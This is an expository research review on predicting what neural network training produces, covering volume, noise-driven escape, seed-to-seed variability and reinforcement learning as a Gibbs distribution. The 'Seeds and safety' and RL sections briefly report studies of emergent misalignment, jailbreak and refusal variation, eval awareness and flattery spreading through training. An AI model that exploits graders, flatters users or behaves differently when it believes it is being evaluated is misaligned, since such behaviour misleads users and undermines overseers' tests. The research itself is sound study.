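The strongest version of the volume hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think this is probably false for real networks. One reason is that even an algorithm designed to sample the posterior would take unrealistically long. The other is that training produces the wrong small-scale distribution. In a bowl-shaped loss without noise, the spread of the weights in a direction with curvature h shrinks as exp(−ht). For curvatures of 1 and 2, the variances therefore differ by a factor of about 400 at time 3, whereas in a Gibbs distribution they would differ by a factor of 2. Noise that is stronger in steep directions also prevents a Gibbs distribution from forming later.

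They endorse two weaker versions. In one, training may distribute the weights wrongly within each low-loss region, but it still chooses between regions in proportion to their volume. The other splits the odds of ending in region A rather than region B into two parts:

log odds = log (volume of A / volume of B) + log (density in A / density in B)

Density here means how much more often training ends at a point than random initialisation would land there. If the hypothesis is true, the volume term is larger than the density term even at the end of training.

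Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a trained network by picking random directions in weight space and finding how far the weights can move in each direction before the network's outputs change by a fixed amount. With n weights, a direction with distance r contributes to the volume in proportion to rⁿ. In a network with a million weights, a distance 1% longer than another therefore contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. The few directions with the longest distances account for almost all the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them.

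The estimate is therefore nearly always too low, and the chance that it is too high by a factor of 10ᵐ or more is at most one in 10ᵐ. So if two sampling methods give different estimates, the larger one is almost certainly closer to the truth. Scherlis and Belrose got larger estimates by sampling flat directions more often, using records that the Adam optimiser already keeps. They estimated that a random initialisation has a chance of one in 10 to the power of 360 million of giving nearly the same outputs as the trained language model Pythia 31M, which is about 12 decimal digits for every weight.

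Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to fit its training images while doing badly on a separate "poison" set. By the end of training, the estimated volume around the poisoned network was smaller than around a normally trained one, although it had been larger for roughly the first 30,000 steps. This supports the link between volume and generalisation. But they deliberately trained the network towards a bad solution, so the result doesn't show that volume determines which solution ordinary training finds. Both estimates are lower bounds, and they say it is unclear how close these are to the true values.

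### Trained networks against typical solutions

The most direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits its training data, then check how well it does on new data. This soon becomes impossible as the training set grows. If all labellings were equally likely, fitting 32 examples with two classes would take about four billion draws, and fitting 600 examples with ten classes would take 10⁶⁰⁰. Peleg and Hein ran this test in 2024 with up to 32 examples, and the random networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD.

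A different method had given the opposite result. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test performance. On four tasks, the solutions with the most volume at low training loss matched or beat those found by SGD on test performance. The advantage was smaller in wider networks.

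Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments supporting the hypothesis used larger training sets. They tested intermediate sizes of 30, 300 and 600 training images, using small classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. For each network, they estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

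They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight space that flips a few weights at a time. It accepts a move with probability

min(1, g at the old accuracies / g at the new accuracies)

This makes the walk less likely to move to common combinations and more likely to move to rare ones. With the correct g, it would visit all combinations equally often. Because g is unknown at first, the algorithm raises its estimate for whichever combination the walk currently occupies, which makes the walk more likely to move elsewhere. Once the visits are nearly even, the algorithm continues with smaller corrections. The longest of these calculations took almost four weeks.

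Among networks that fitted every training image, the density had a sharp peak at one test accuracy, and the peak became sharper with more training data. Nearly all solutions therefore had about the same accuracy, as typicality requires. But networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set did better than the typical solution. The results for the smallest network, with about 76,000 weights, were:

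| Training images | Digits: typical solution | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical solution | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 images, a prediction based on volume would badly underestimate the trained network's performance. The gap narrowed in every comparison as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, it narrowed in eight of twelve comparisons and widened slightly or moderately in the other four. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly determines the result as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues. It also fits the close match that Mingard and colleagues found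 with 10,000 training images.

The trend depends partly on how one measures the gap. The difference in percentage points has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On the digits, the typical solution made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network when there were 30 training images and 2.2 times as many when there were 600, so by this measure gradient descent's advantage grew. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that the two accuracies will eventually meet is therefore mixed, and the experiments stop at 600 images.

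Batch noise, which plays the role of temperature, does not explain why training finds better solutions in these networks. Gradient descent on the full training set had higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases.

### How long it takes to escape

A run that starts in the wrong region might still reach the right one if it continues for long enough. Under uniform noise, the time to cross a ridge of height ΔL grows as exp(ΔL/T). For SGD with a squared-error loss, the noise depends on the loss itself. The gradient from one example is its error multiplied by the slope of the network's output, so smaller errors give weaker noise. In a direction with curvature h, the variance of the single-example gradients is about 2hL, which makes the effective temperature

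T(L) = ηhL/S

for learning rate η and batch size S. Climbing from a minimum with loss L₀ to a ridge with loss L₁ then multiplies the waiting time by the exponential of

∫ dL/T(L) = (S/ηh) × log(L₁/L₀)

and the time grows as a power of the ratio between the losses:

time ∝ (L₁/L₀)^(S/ηh)

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2022) derived a law of this kind in *Power-Law Escape Rate of SGD*, with a correction for the number of steep directions.

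For a minimum with loss 0.01, a ridge with loss 0.1, a curvature of 10, a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 4, the exponent in the power law is 8, so the ridge multiplies the waiting time by 100 million. Raising the ridge to 0.2 makes the wait another 256 times as long. If the noise were uniform and the original ridge caused the same delay, this increase would make the wait about 800 million times as long. Lowering the loss at the minimum to 0.0001 instead, with the ridge still at 0.1, makes the wait 10¹⁶ times as long under the power law but only about 8 times as long under uniform noise.

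High ridges therefore obstruct SGD less than the usual formula implies, while a nearly perfect fit is much harder to leave. At a perfect fit the noise vanishes, so the network never escapes. The exponent is also proportional to the batch size, so in this example a batch of 32 would increase it to 64.

In a large network, a training run may not need to cross ridges of higher loss. Huang and Deng describe a proof that in sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, all weight settings with loss below any given value form a single connected region. But the proof doesn't show how long a run would take to move through that region.

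Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, compare the movement of a network's weights during training to diffusion through a porous material. In two small language models that continued training on their original data, the weights' distance from the start grew roughly as the cube root of time, whereas in Brownian motion it grows as the square root. At that rate, a thousand times as many steps would move the weights about 10 times as far, instead of about 32. In their theory, SGD settles locally into a modified Bayesian posterior that gives more probability to solutions SGD can easily reach.

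They tested this on small networks that separate two groups of points. SGD put more probability on one cluster of solutions than the posterior did, and after the correction the two distributions nearly matched. They set the correction's one free scale to whichever value fitted best, so the close match is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Ageing and glass

Glass forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to rearrange and reach equilibrium. The glass then keeps changing, but more and more slowly, which physicists call ageing. They detect it by checking how much a sample changes over an hour, because that amount depends on the sample's age if it is ageing but not if it is in equilibrium.

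Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) applied this test to neural networks in *Comparing Dynamics*, measuring how far the weights moved after different amounts of training. Large networks slowed down as training went on, seemingly because the number of flat directions grew, not because ridges trapped them. Once the loss was close to zero, the weights diffused along the bottom of the loss surface. Networks too small for their data behaved much more like ordinary glass.

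The equilibrium view has difficulty both with networks that can fit every training example and with networks that cannot. The first kind has few ridges to cross, but its noise dies out, while the second keeps its noise but may get stuck, as a glass does. Many large language models are of the second kind, but experiments on small classifiers are not enough to tell whether they get stuck in this way.

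In grokking, a network seems to get stuck and later escape. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, propose that memorising the training examples is like cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and that the later generalisation is like the glass slowly relaxing. They studied a small transformer learning arithmetic modulo 67 and used an algorithm related to Wang–Landau to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

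Solutions that generalise occupied far more volume than those that memorise, yet ordinary training stayed among the memorising ones for a long time. An earlier theory explained this delay, known as grokking, as a first-order phase transition, in which a system must pass through rare intermediate states. Zhang and colleagues found no such bottleneck, because the volume did not dip anywhere between memorising and generalising. An optimiser they built to push the network away from states it had already visited almost eliminated the delay. It often found generalising solutions with large weights, which counts against the theory that grokking happens only because weight decay slowly shrinks the weights.

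The absence of a bottleneck is less certain than the difference in volume. Their map has only two coordinates, loss and accuracy, so two networks that match on both appear at the same point even if a high barrier separates them in weight space. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues for a trap, using a linear network that first settles on too simple a solution and then suddenly escapes through noise. This network never memorises its data, and the paper suggests that people may be using the word "grokking" for several different processes.

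Even after grokking, a trained network can differ from a typical solution. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan et al., 2026) compared a transformer trained with AdamW to one sampled from the solutions that occupy the most volume. Both had perfect test accuracy on addition modulo 67. The researchers then trained both networks to memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train them on the original examples. Accuracy on the original test fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and 95% for the sampled one. When the new examples also followed an addition rule, the figures were about 97% and 100%.

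The two networks also stored the task differently. In one of the attention layer's matrices, the trained network used the equivalent of about 2 independent directions and the sampled network about 97. The experiment repeated the memorising step ten times but started from only one network of each kind, so it can't show how much networks of the same kind vary. Still, a prediction based on volume could be exactly right about accuracy here but wrong about how easily the network forgets.

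### Solutions that no practical run finds

In some problems, the equilibrium solution exists but no known efficient method can find it. Suppose a single artificial neuron has N weights, each +1 or −1, and must learn to copy the labels that a hidden neuron of the same kind gives to random inputs. For large N, with more than about 1.25N examples, the hidden neuron's own weights are essentially the only ones that fit, so the equilibrium distribution at zero temperature predicts perfect generalisation. But Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the best efficient algorithm they knew of succeeds only above about 1.49N examples. Between these two values, the equilibrium distribution describes the solutions correctly but does not predict what any practical run will find.

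The opposite can happen when the labels are random. Nearly all the solutions for such a neuron are then isolated from one another and very hard to reach. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) showed that rare, dense clusters of solutions also exist, and that simple algorithms can succeed by finding them.

The networks that Pakman and colleagues studied also have weights of +1 or −1, so such clusters might explain part of gradient descent's advantage over typical solutions. Repeating their measurements with continuous weights and the same small training sets would show how much of that advantage comes from restricting the weights to two values.

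## Which properties come out the same in every run

Engineers can find out whether a property of a trained network is predictable by training the same network several times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results. The seed is a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Engineers don't need to know first whether training converges, reaches equilibrium or gets stuck.

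### What repetition can show

The physicist Edwin Jaynes explained the logic of this test in his 1985 paper *Macroscopic Prediction*. He argued that if a large-scale result is reproducible, "all microscopic details that were not reproduced, must be irrelevant" for predicting it (quoted in the forum post *An Undergraduate Reading Of*).

Suppose someone heats one end of a metal bar a hundred times and measures the same heat flow each time. The atoms started in different positions every time, so their exact starting positions can't matter. This argument applies even though the bar is not in equilibrium. Jaynes's other examples include lasers and smoothly flowing liquids. His method of prediction, which *Naive Comments* discusses, counts the possible histories of a system that fit the known facts, whereas ordinary entropy counts only its possible states.

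For a neural network, the controlled conditions are usually the architecture, data, loss and training settings. If a property has the same value for every seed, one can predict it without knowing the initial weights or the path of training. If it varies between seeds, a formula that leaves out the seed can't predict its value in a single run, but might still predict how often each value occurs.

Agreement between seeds shows that a result is predictable in principle, but not how to predict it. It also doesn't show that the objective alone explains the result, because the runs share an architecture, a dataset and an optimiser too. For example, the image generators that Kamb and Ganguli studied assemble pictures from local patches, but if they had reached the lowest possible loss, they would have copied their training images.

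### Why size steadies only some quantities

Suppose a network learns each of N facts independently with a probability of 80%. Across runs, the share it learns averages 80%, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/N). That is 4 percentage points for 100 facts and 0.4 points for 10,000. The spread falls as 1/√N, like the spread in a gas's pressure, so the share self-averages.

Now suppose all the facts follow from one rule, which the network either learns early in training or never learns. If it learns the rule with probability 80%, the average score is still 80%, but each run scores either 100% or 0%. The standard deviation across runs is 40 points, however large N is.

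Most real cases probably lie in between. If the correlation between any two facts is ρ, the variance of the share is

0.16 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Only the second term vanishes as N grows. With 10,000 facts and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation is 4 points, ten times as large as for independent facts. Self-averaging therefore requires both many degrees of freedom and no common cause that affects many of them at once.

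Physical systems have the same limitation. When a small magnet cools without an outside field, its magnetisation reaches nearly the same strength every time, but its north pole can end up pointing either way. Adding more atoms makes the direction harder to reverse later but does not determine it in advance.

### A hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) was an early demonstration of such a difference. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to classify whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence does not imply the second, but some copies always classified such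 pairs as implications, and accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the order of the batches and the initial weights of a small output layer. As with the clusters that Saphra's colleagues described, the copies that used syntax ended up in a different low-loss region from those that only compared the words. Both strategies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, so the split could not be detected from accuracy on those sentences.

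One run can score better than another by luck when the test set is small, even if the networks are equally good. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences between networks for two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times on the same task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. With the luck of the test set removed, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08 points. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore came from the limited test set. The larger model, which has about three times as many weights, had about ten times as much real variation between runs.

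### Ten seeds at five sizes

Fine-tuning is short and starts from a finished model, so it might not be representative. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, nearly all runs had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

The models agreed much less on individual answers. Their Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was about 0.5 by the end of training. If a test has four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. An engineer could predict a model's score from the scores of other runs, but would often be wrong about its answer to a particular question.

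Models with equal average loss can also disagree in this way. Suppose model A gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one context and 1/8 in another, and model B does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 2 bits per word.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of language models trained with different seeds. Between roughly steps 16 and 256, the runs became more alike because they were all learning how common each word is. Over the next 2,000 steps or so, they grew apart because each learned to use context somewhat differently, although the loss of every run kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

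Agreement between the models also depended on the type of word. The models agreed well on frequent words and function words such as "the". On rare words, trained models were further apart than untrained ones.

Larger models do seem to agree more from run to run, possibly because they fit the data better rather than because they average over many weights. Next-word prediction has only one best set of probabilities, which are those of the data. As Fehlauer and colleagues point out, models that fitted the data perfectly would all make the same predictions, and larger models come closer to that fit. The data constrain predictions involving rare words least, because they contain few examples of them.

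Even at the largest size, 410 million weights, the loss spiked suddenly in two of the ten runs, and both ended with unusually low accuracy. The statistics of their weights had diverged from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final performance from such statistics until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, which is too late to save much computation.

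Accuracy also varies more between runs on some benchmarks than on others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for models with 1.3 billion weights trained with eight seeds. Perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, was relatively stable, as was accuracy on one benchmark. Accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly, even when the researchers fixed the order of the data and changed only the initial weights.

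### Abilities that split into two groups

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that such jumps can occur when each training run either learns the ability or doesn't, and the probability of learning it changes gradually with size. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not.

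As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score jumped from low to high when the successful cluster became the largest. Training one network at each size could therefore show either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seed. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so one failed run doesn't show that a network size is too small.

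The scoring could have created the clusters, since an answer with one wrong digit counted as wrong. But the clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst-predicted part of each answer, which has no pass/fail threshold.

Two further experiments, with 80 seeds per setting, show that size can remove a split or create one. In the first, Zhao and colleagues took language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Runs with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one that scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format and one that scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Every run with 1.5 billion weights scored about 25% or higher.

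In the second experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "the dog that can bark will run" into a question by moving "will" to the front, while a simpler rule moves "can" because it comes first. Both rules fitted the training questions. On test sentences that distinguish the rules, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned varied with the seed. Similarly, a larger magnet holds its direction more firmly, but its size doesn't determine which direction that is.

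Across 80 seeds, the distribution of training loss had one smooth peak, while the loss on multiple-choice questions fell into clusters. A theory could therefore predict the training loss of every run almost exactly without predicting which runs had acquired the ability.

### When small changes stop mattering

Runs can separate very early. *The Butterfly Effect* trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it at some point and slightly changed the copy's weights. It then trained both versions on the same batches in the same order, so that nothing else differed. After training, it mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions and measured how much higher the training loss was for the mixtures than for the two networks. If the mixtures have a higher loss, a barrier separates the two networks, and they have settled in different basins of the loss surface.

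Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. After only 0.5% of training, the same change had a much smaller effect. Past the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier. Reordering the neurons to line up the two networks did not lower the barriers, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their neurons.

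Wider, shallower networks were less sensitive, which fits the theory that an infinitely wide network behaves the same for almost every choice of initial weights. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training also reduced sensitivity, but even together these changes did not eliminate the barriers at initialisation. Sensitivity was generally lower in fine-tuning, though some language models were more sensitive the longer they had been pretrained.

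Early sensitivity limits thermodynamic prediction only if the property of interest depends on which bowl a network ends up in, as the grammar of the BERT copies did. In a gas, a slight push to one molecule soon changes the paths of all the others, but the pressure stays the same. The image classifiers likewise reached similar accuracy despite the barriers between them.

### Seeds and safety

Researchers have begun to test whether behaviour that matters for safety repeats across runs. One such behaviour is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Two models showed the effect with both seeds,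 and three showed it with only one.

The cut-off for statistical significance makes this outcome look more either-or than it is. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B became worse by 0.99 points with one seed, which did not count as misalignment, and by 2.06 with the other, which did. Qwen3-235B became worse by 1.02 and 1.21 points, and both counted. The size of the effect does seem to vary, since it was 3.06 and 4.42 points in DeepSeek-V3.1, but two seeds are too few to show whether the runs fall into separate groups.

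Too few test questions can also make runs look more different than they are. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compares runs with different training schedules, looking for cases where alignment did not match what the training loss would predict. The largest discrepancy between two runs was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only 2 to 5 points on sets of 200 or more. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measured gender bias varied widely between seeds, and suspected that unreliable tests exaggerated the differences between models.

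In other studies, the direction of an effect repeats better than its size. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a Korean model with 27 billion weights to answer in a certain style raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three seeds. Only the largest increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds of the same training recipe differed by at most 2.3 points in how often models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, but by up to 8 points in how often they wrongly refused harmless ones.

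The same runs can agree on one trait and differ widely on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model trained three times, with different seeds, to reason in Greek. It reasoned in Greek after every run, but the share of its responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

Overall rates can also hide differences in which requests a model refuses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 between models from the same pretraining run and at 0.81 between models from separate runs on the same data. Sharing a seed raised the correlation between separate runs only to 0.84. A seed does not control tiny rounding differences, which could be enough to separate two runs if language models are as sensitive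 early in training as the image classifiers were. In Jaynes's terms, such details are relevant to a model's refusals, even though engineers do not normally control them.

### Agreement between different networks

Diffusion models with different architectures often produce nearly the same image from the same starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli's formula may explain why. If it explains 90% of the variation in the images from each of two networks, those images must correlate with each other at 0.8 or more. The training loss penalises every error in the predicted noise at every pixel, and when the network can use only local patches, a single function minimises that loss. An early choice in training therefore has little effect on the result, whereas in the question-forming task it could select between two equally good rules.

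Internal development can also repeat across runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in language models trained with four different seeds, though with some differences that the researchers did not trace. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that small language models went through a stage of doing worse than chance on a task involving repeated names. This dip appeared in all nine runs, whether the researchers had varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights, but its depth varied. Accuracy fell to 15% in one run and only to 36% in another.

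How similar two networks seem depends on the measure. Fehlauer and colleagues give two extreme cases. Untrained models assign almost equal probabilities to all words, so their predictions are nearly identical, but the tiny remaining differences are random and almost uncorrelated between models. Two models that have learned only word frequencies can make almost perfectly correlated predictions even if one is much more confident than the other. Measures of internal representations can conflict too. Mutlu's pairs of digit classifiers had different activations, but new classifiers trained on either network's activations did equally well. A theory might therefore predict what information a network represents without predicting how its activations are arranged.

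### Predicting the odds

A property is likely to repeat across runs if the loss tightly constrains it, or if it averages many contributions that have no strong common cause. Training loss and accuracy on broad tests usually repeat, apart from occasional failed runs. Answers to single questions, predictions of rare words and the rules a network applies to unfamiliar cases often vary between runs, and making the network larger does not reliably make them repeat.

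For an either-or property, only the share of runs with each outcome self-averages, and measuring that share takes many runs. If one run in ten acquires a harmful habit, a study with three runs has a 73% chance of missing it, and a study with ten runs has a 35% chance. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 runs. Zhao and colleagues could do 80 or more runs because their models were small or needed only brief retraining, but most of the safety studies used two or three.

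## What changes under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL), which follows a language model's initial training to predict text, can make rare behaviors common. The model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The grader may be a program that tests the model's code, or another model that imitates human judgements. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that RL now generally uses more computation than the initial training on text.

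### A Gibbs distribution over answers

A model trained purely for reward can end up far from ordinary language, with answers that exploit mistakes in the grader. To limit this, developers can subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. The objective for a new model π is then

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss the model that maximises this objective. It gives an answer x with reward r(x) the probability

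π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two steps. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

This is a Gibbs distribution with β as temperature and negative reward as energy. The starting model, π₀, has the same role as volume in the formula for functions, because it determines how probable each answer is before the reward is applied. Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayesian inference, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence.

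The result needs no assumption about batch noise or step size. It also avoids the problem that one training run gives only a single draw from an equilibrium distribution over weights. Here the distribution is over answers, and we can draw from it as many times as we want by sampling one trained model. Ergodicity across weight space therefore doesn't matter, provided that training reaches the optimum.

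### Behaviour too rare to reinforce

Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.05. The reward then multiplies the behaviour's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million. If the starting model produces it with probability 10⁻⁹, its odds at the optimum are 0.485 to 1, a probability of about a third.

But training can only reinforce the behaviour after sampling it. A million samples from the starting model would contain it 0.001 times on average, so about 999 in 1,000 runs of that length would never produce it. Lowering the temperature β from 0.06 to 0.04 raises the behaviour's probability at the optimum from 1.7% to 98.6%, but does not make it any more likely to appear in samples from the starting model.

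Large runs draw many more samples. Lambert says that Beam, a language model from the company Reflection, went through more than 100 million rollouts (complete attempts at a task). If the probability stayed at 10⁻⁹, the behaviour would appear in about one in ten such runs.

GRPO, a widely used training method, illustrates why unseen behaviour gets no reinforcement. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, GRPO strongly reinforces the successful answer. If all eight get 0, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal.

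Training can sometimes reach a rare behaviour through a series of easier steps. If the behaviour consists of three independent steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand, all three together have a probability of 10⁻⁹. A grader that gives partial credit for the first step would reward it about 1,000 times in a million samples. Training on other answers can also raise the behaviour's probability, because all answers depend on the same weights. The calculation therefore applies to behaviour that earns no reward until it is complete and has little in common with anything else that training rewards.

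Even without this problem, the formula describes the end of training, and developers may stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance from its starting point. An idealised version of training suggests why. If the log-probability of each answer grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward, then after time t

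π_t(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(t × r(x))

This is the penalised optimum with β = 1/t, so stopping at t = 20 has the same effect as training to the optimum with β = 0.05. Training time acts as an inverse temperature, much as it did in the formula Wurgaft and colleagues used for transformers.

The stopping point can matter in practice too. OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, two versions of an open language model with 32 billion weights, had the same training data at every stage, but OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RL. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that OLMo 3.1 mentioned being under evaluation roughly twice as often. Such mentions were almost absent during the initial training on text, became more common when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply during preference training and rose again under RL. Someone who knew only their frequency at one stage could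 easily have predicted the wrong trend for the next.

### A model that generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own answers instead of a fixed dataset, so each update also changes the data for the next one. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this shift in the data as a central cause of instability in large RL networks.

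The feedback gives common behaviours an advantage over rare ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much one batch of training under GRPO adds to the log-weight of a behaviour:

increase = κη × f × Ā

Here f is the fraction of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over other answers in the same group, and κη is a constant set by the training recipe. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one found in 1% of answers therefore grows ten million times as fast as one found in a fraction 10⁻⁹ of answers. In the idealised version, both would grow at the same rate.

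For this reason, a better strategy can fall further behind a more common one. Suppose strategy A makes up 10% of answers and earns 0.6, strategy B makes up 1% and earns 1, and all other answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.07, so A's growth is proportional to 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.07) = 0.053, and B's to 0.01 × (1 − 0.07) = 0.0093. A grows almost six times as fast, and its larger share gives it a further advantage in the next batch. With exact gradients and unlimited time, B should still overtake A, but a real run may stop sampling B long before then. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses a simple model to study how it depends on the policy's state before RL.

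If A and B earned the same reward, the penalised optimum would keep their starting ratio. Without a penalty, every mixture would earn the same reward, so chance in sampling could determine which mixture training produces. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for this competition that resemble those for competing species, plus noise that averages to zero. The noise can still eliminate a strategy, because a strategy that becomes rare enough stops appearing in the samples.

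RL gives the starting point more influence, but that influence can be predictable. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an attempt to predict the effects of RL from the checkpoint just before it. How common a behaviour was at that checkpoint was informative, but RL changed some behaviours dramatically. Adding each behaviour's advantage under the reward improved the predictions, and the report compares predicted with actual reward gains across 318 training runs. This method requires sampling the starting model, though not looking at its weights, so the objective and the settings are not enough to make the predictions.

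*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also applies equilibrium-style theory to the weights of an RL agent. The agent learns to reach a piece of cheese in a small grid world, where the cheese is often in the top-left corner. It first moves up and left with equal probability, then heads reliably for the top-left region, and finally goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. With each stage, the policy becomes more complex and its regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, decreases. We would expect this order if training trades complexity against reward, as a physical system trades entropy against energy. However, this setting is much simpler than that of a language model, and the agent is almost certain to find the cheese sometimes.

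### How unrewarded traits spread

Breeders who select animals for one feature often change others by accident. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the same effect in RL with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes between generations. Let s(x) be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω(x) be the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. The equation is

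change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The second term is zero if the trait depends only on the text of the answer, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model produced it. The term can matter for traits defined by a model's internal activations, since an update can change how the model represents the same answer. To illustrate the first term, suppose 20% of answers flatter the user and an update multiplies the probability of each one by 1.1. The covariance is 0.02, and the share of flattering answers rises to 22%, whether or not the grader looks for flattery.

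Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model's choice. The sum of their covariance estimates closely followed the measured change in this influence over 100 updates.

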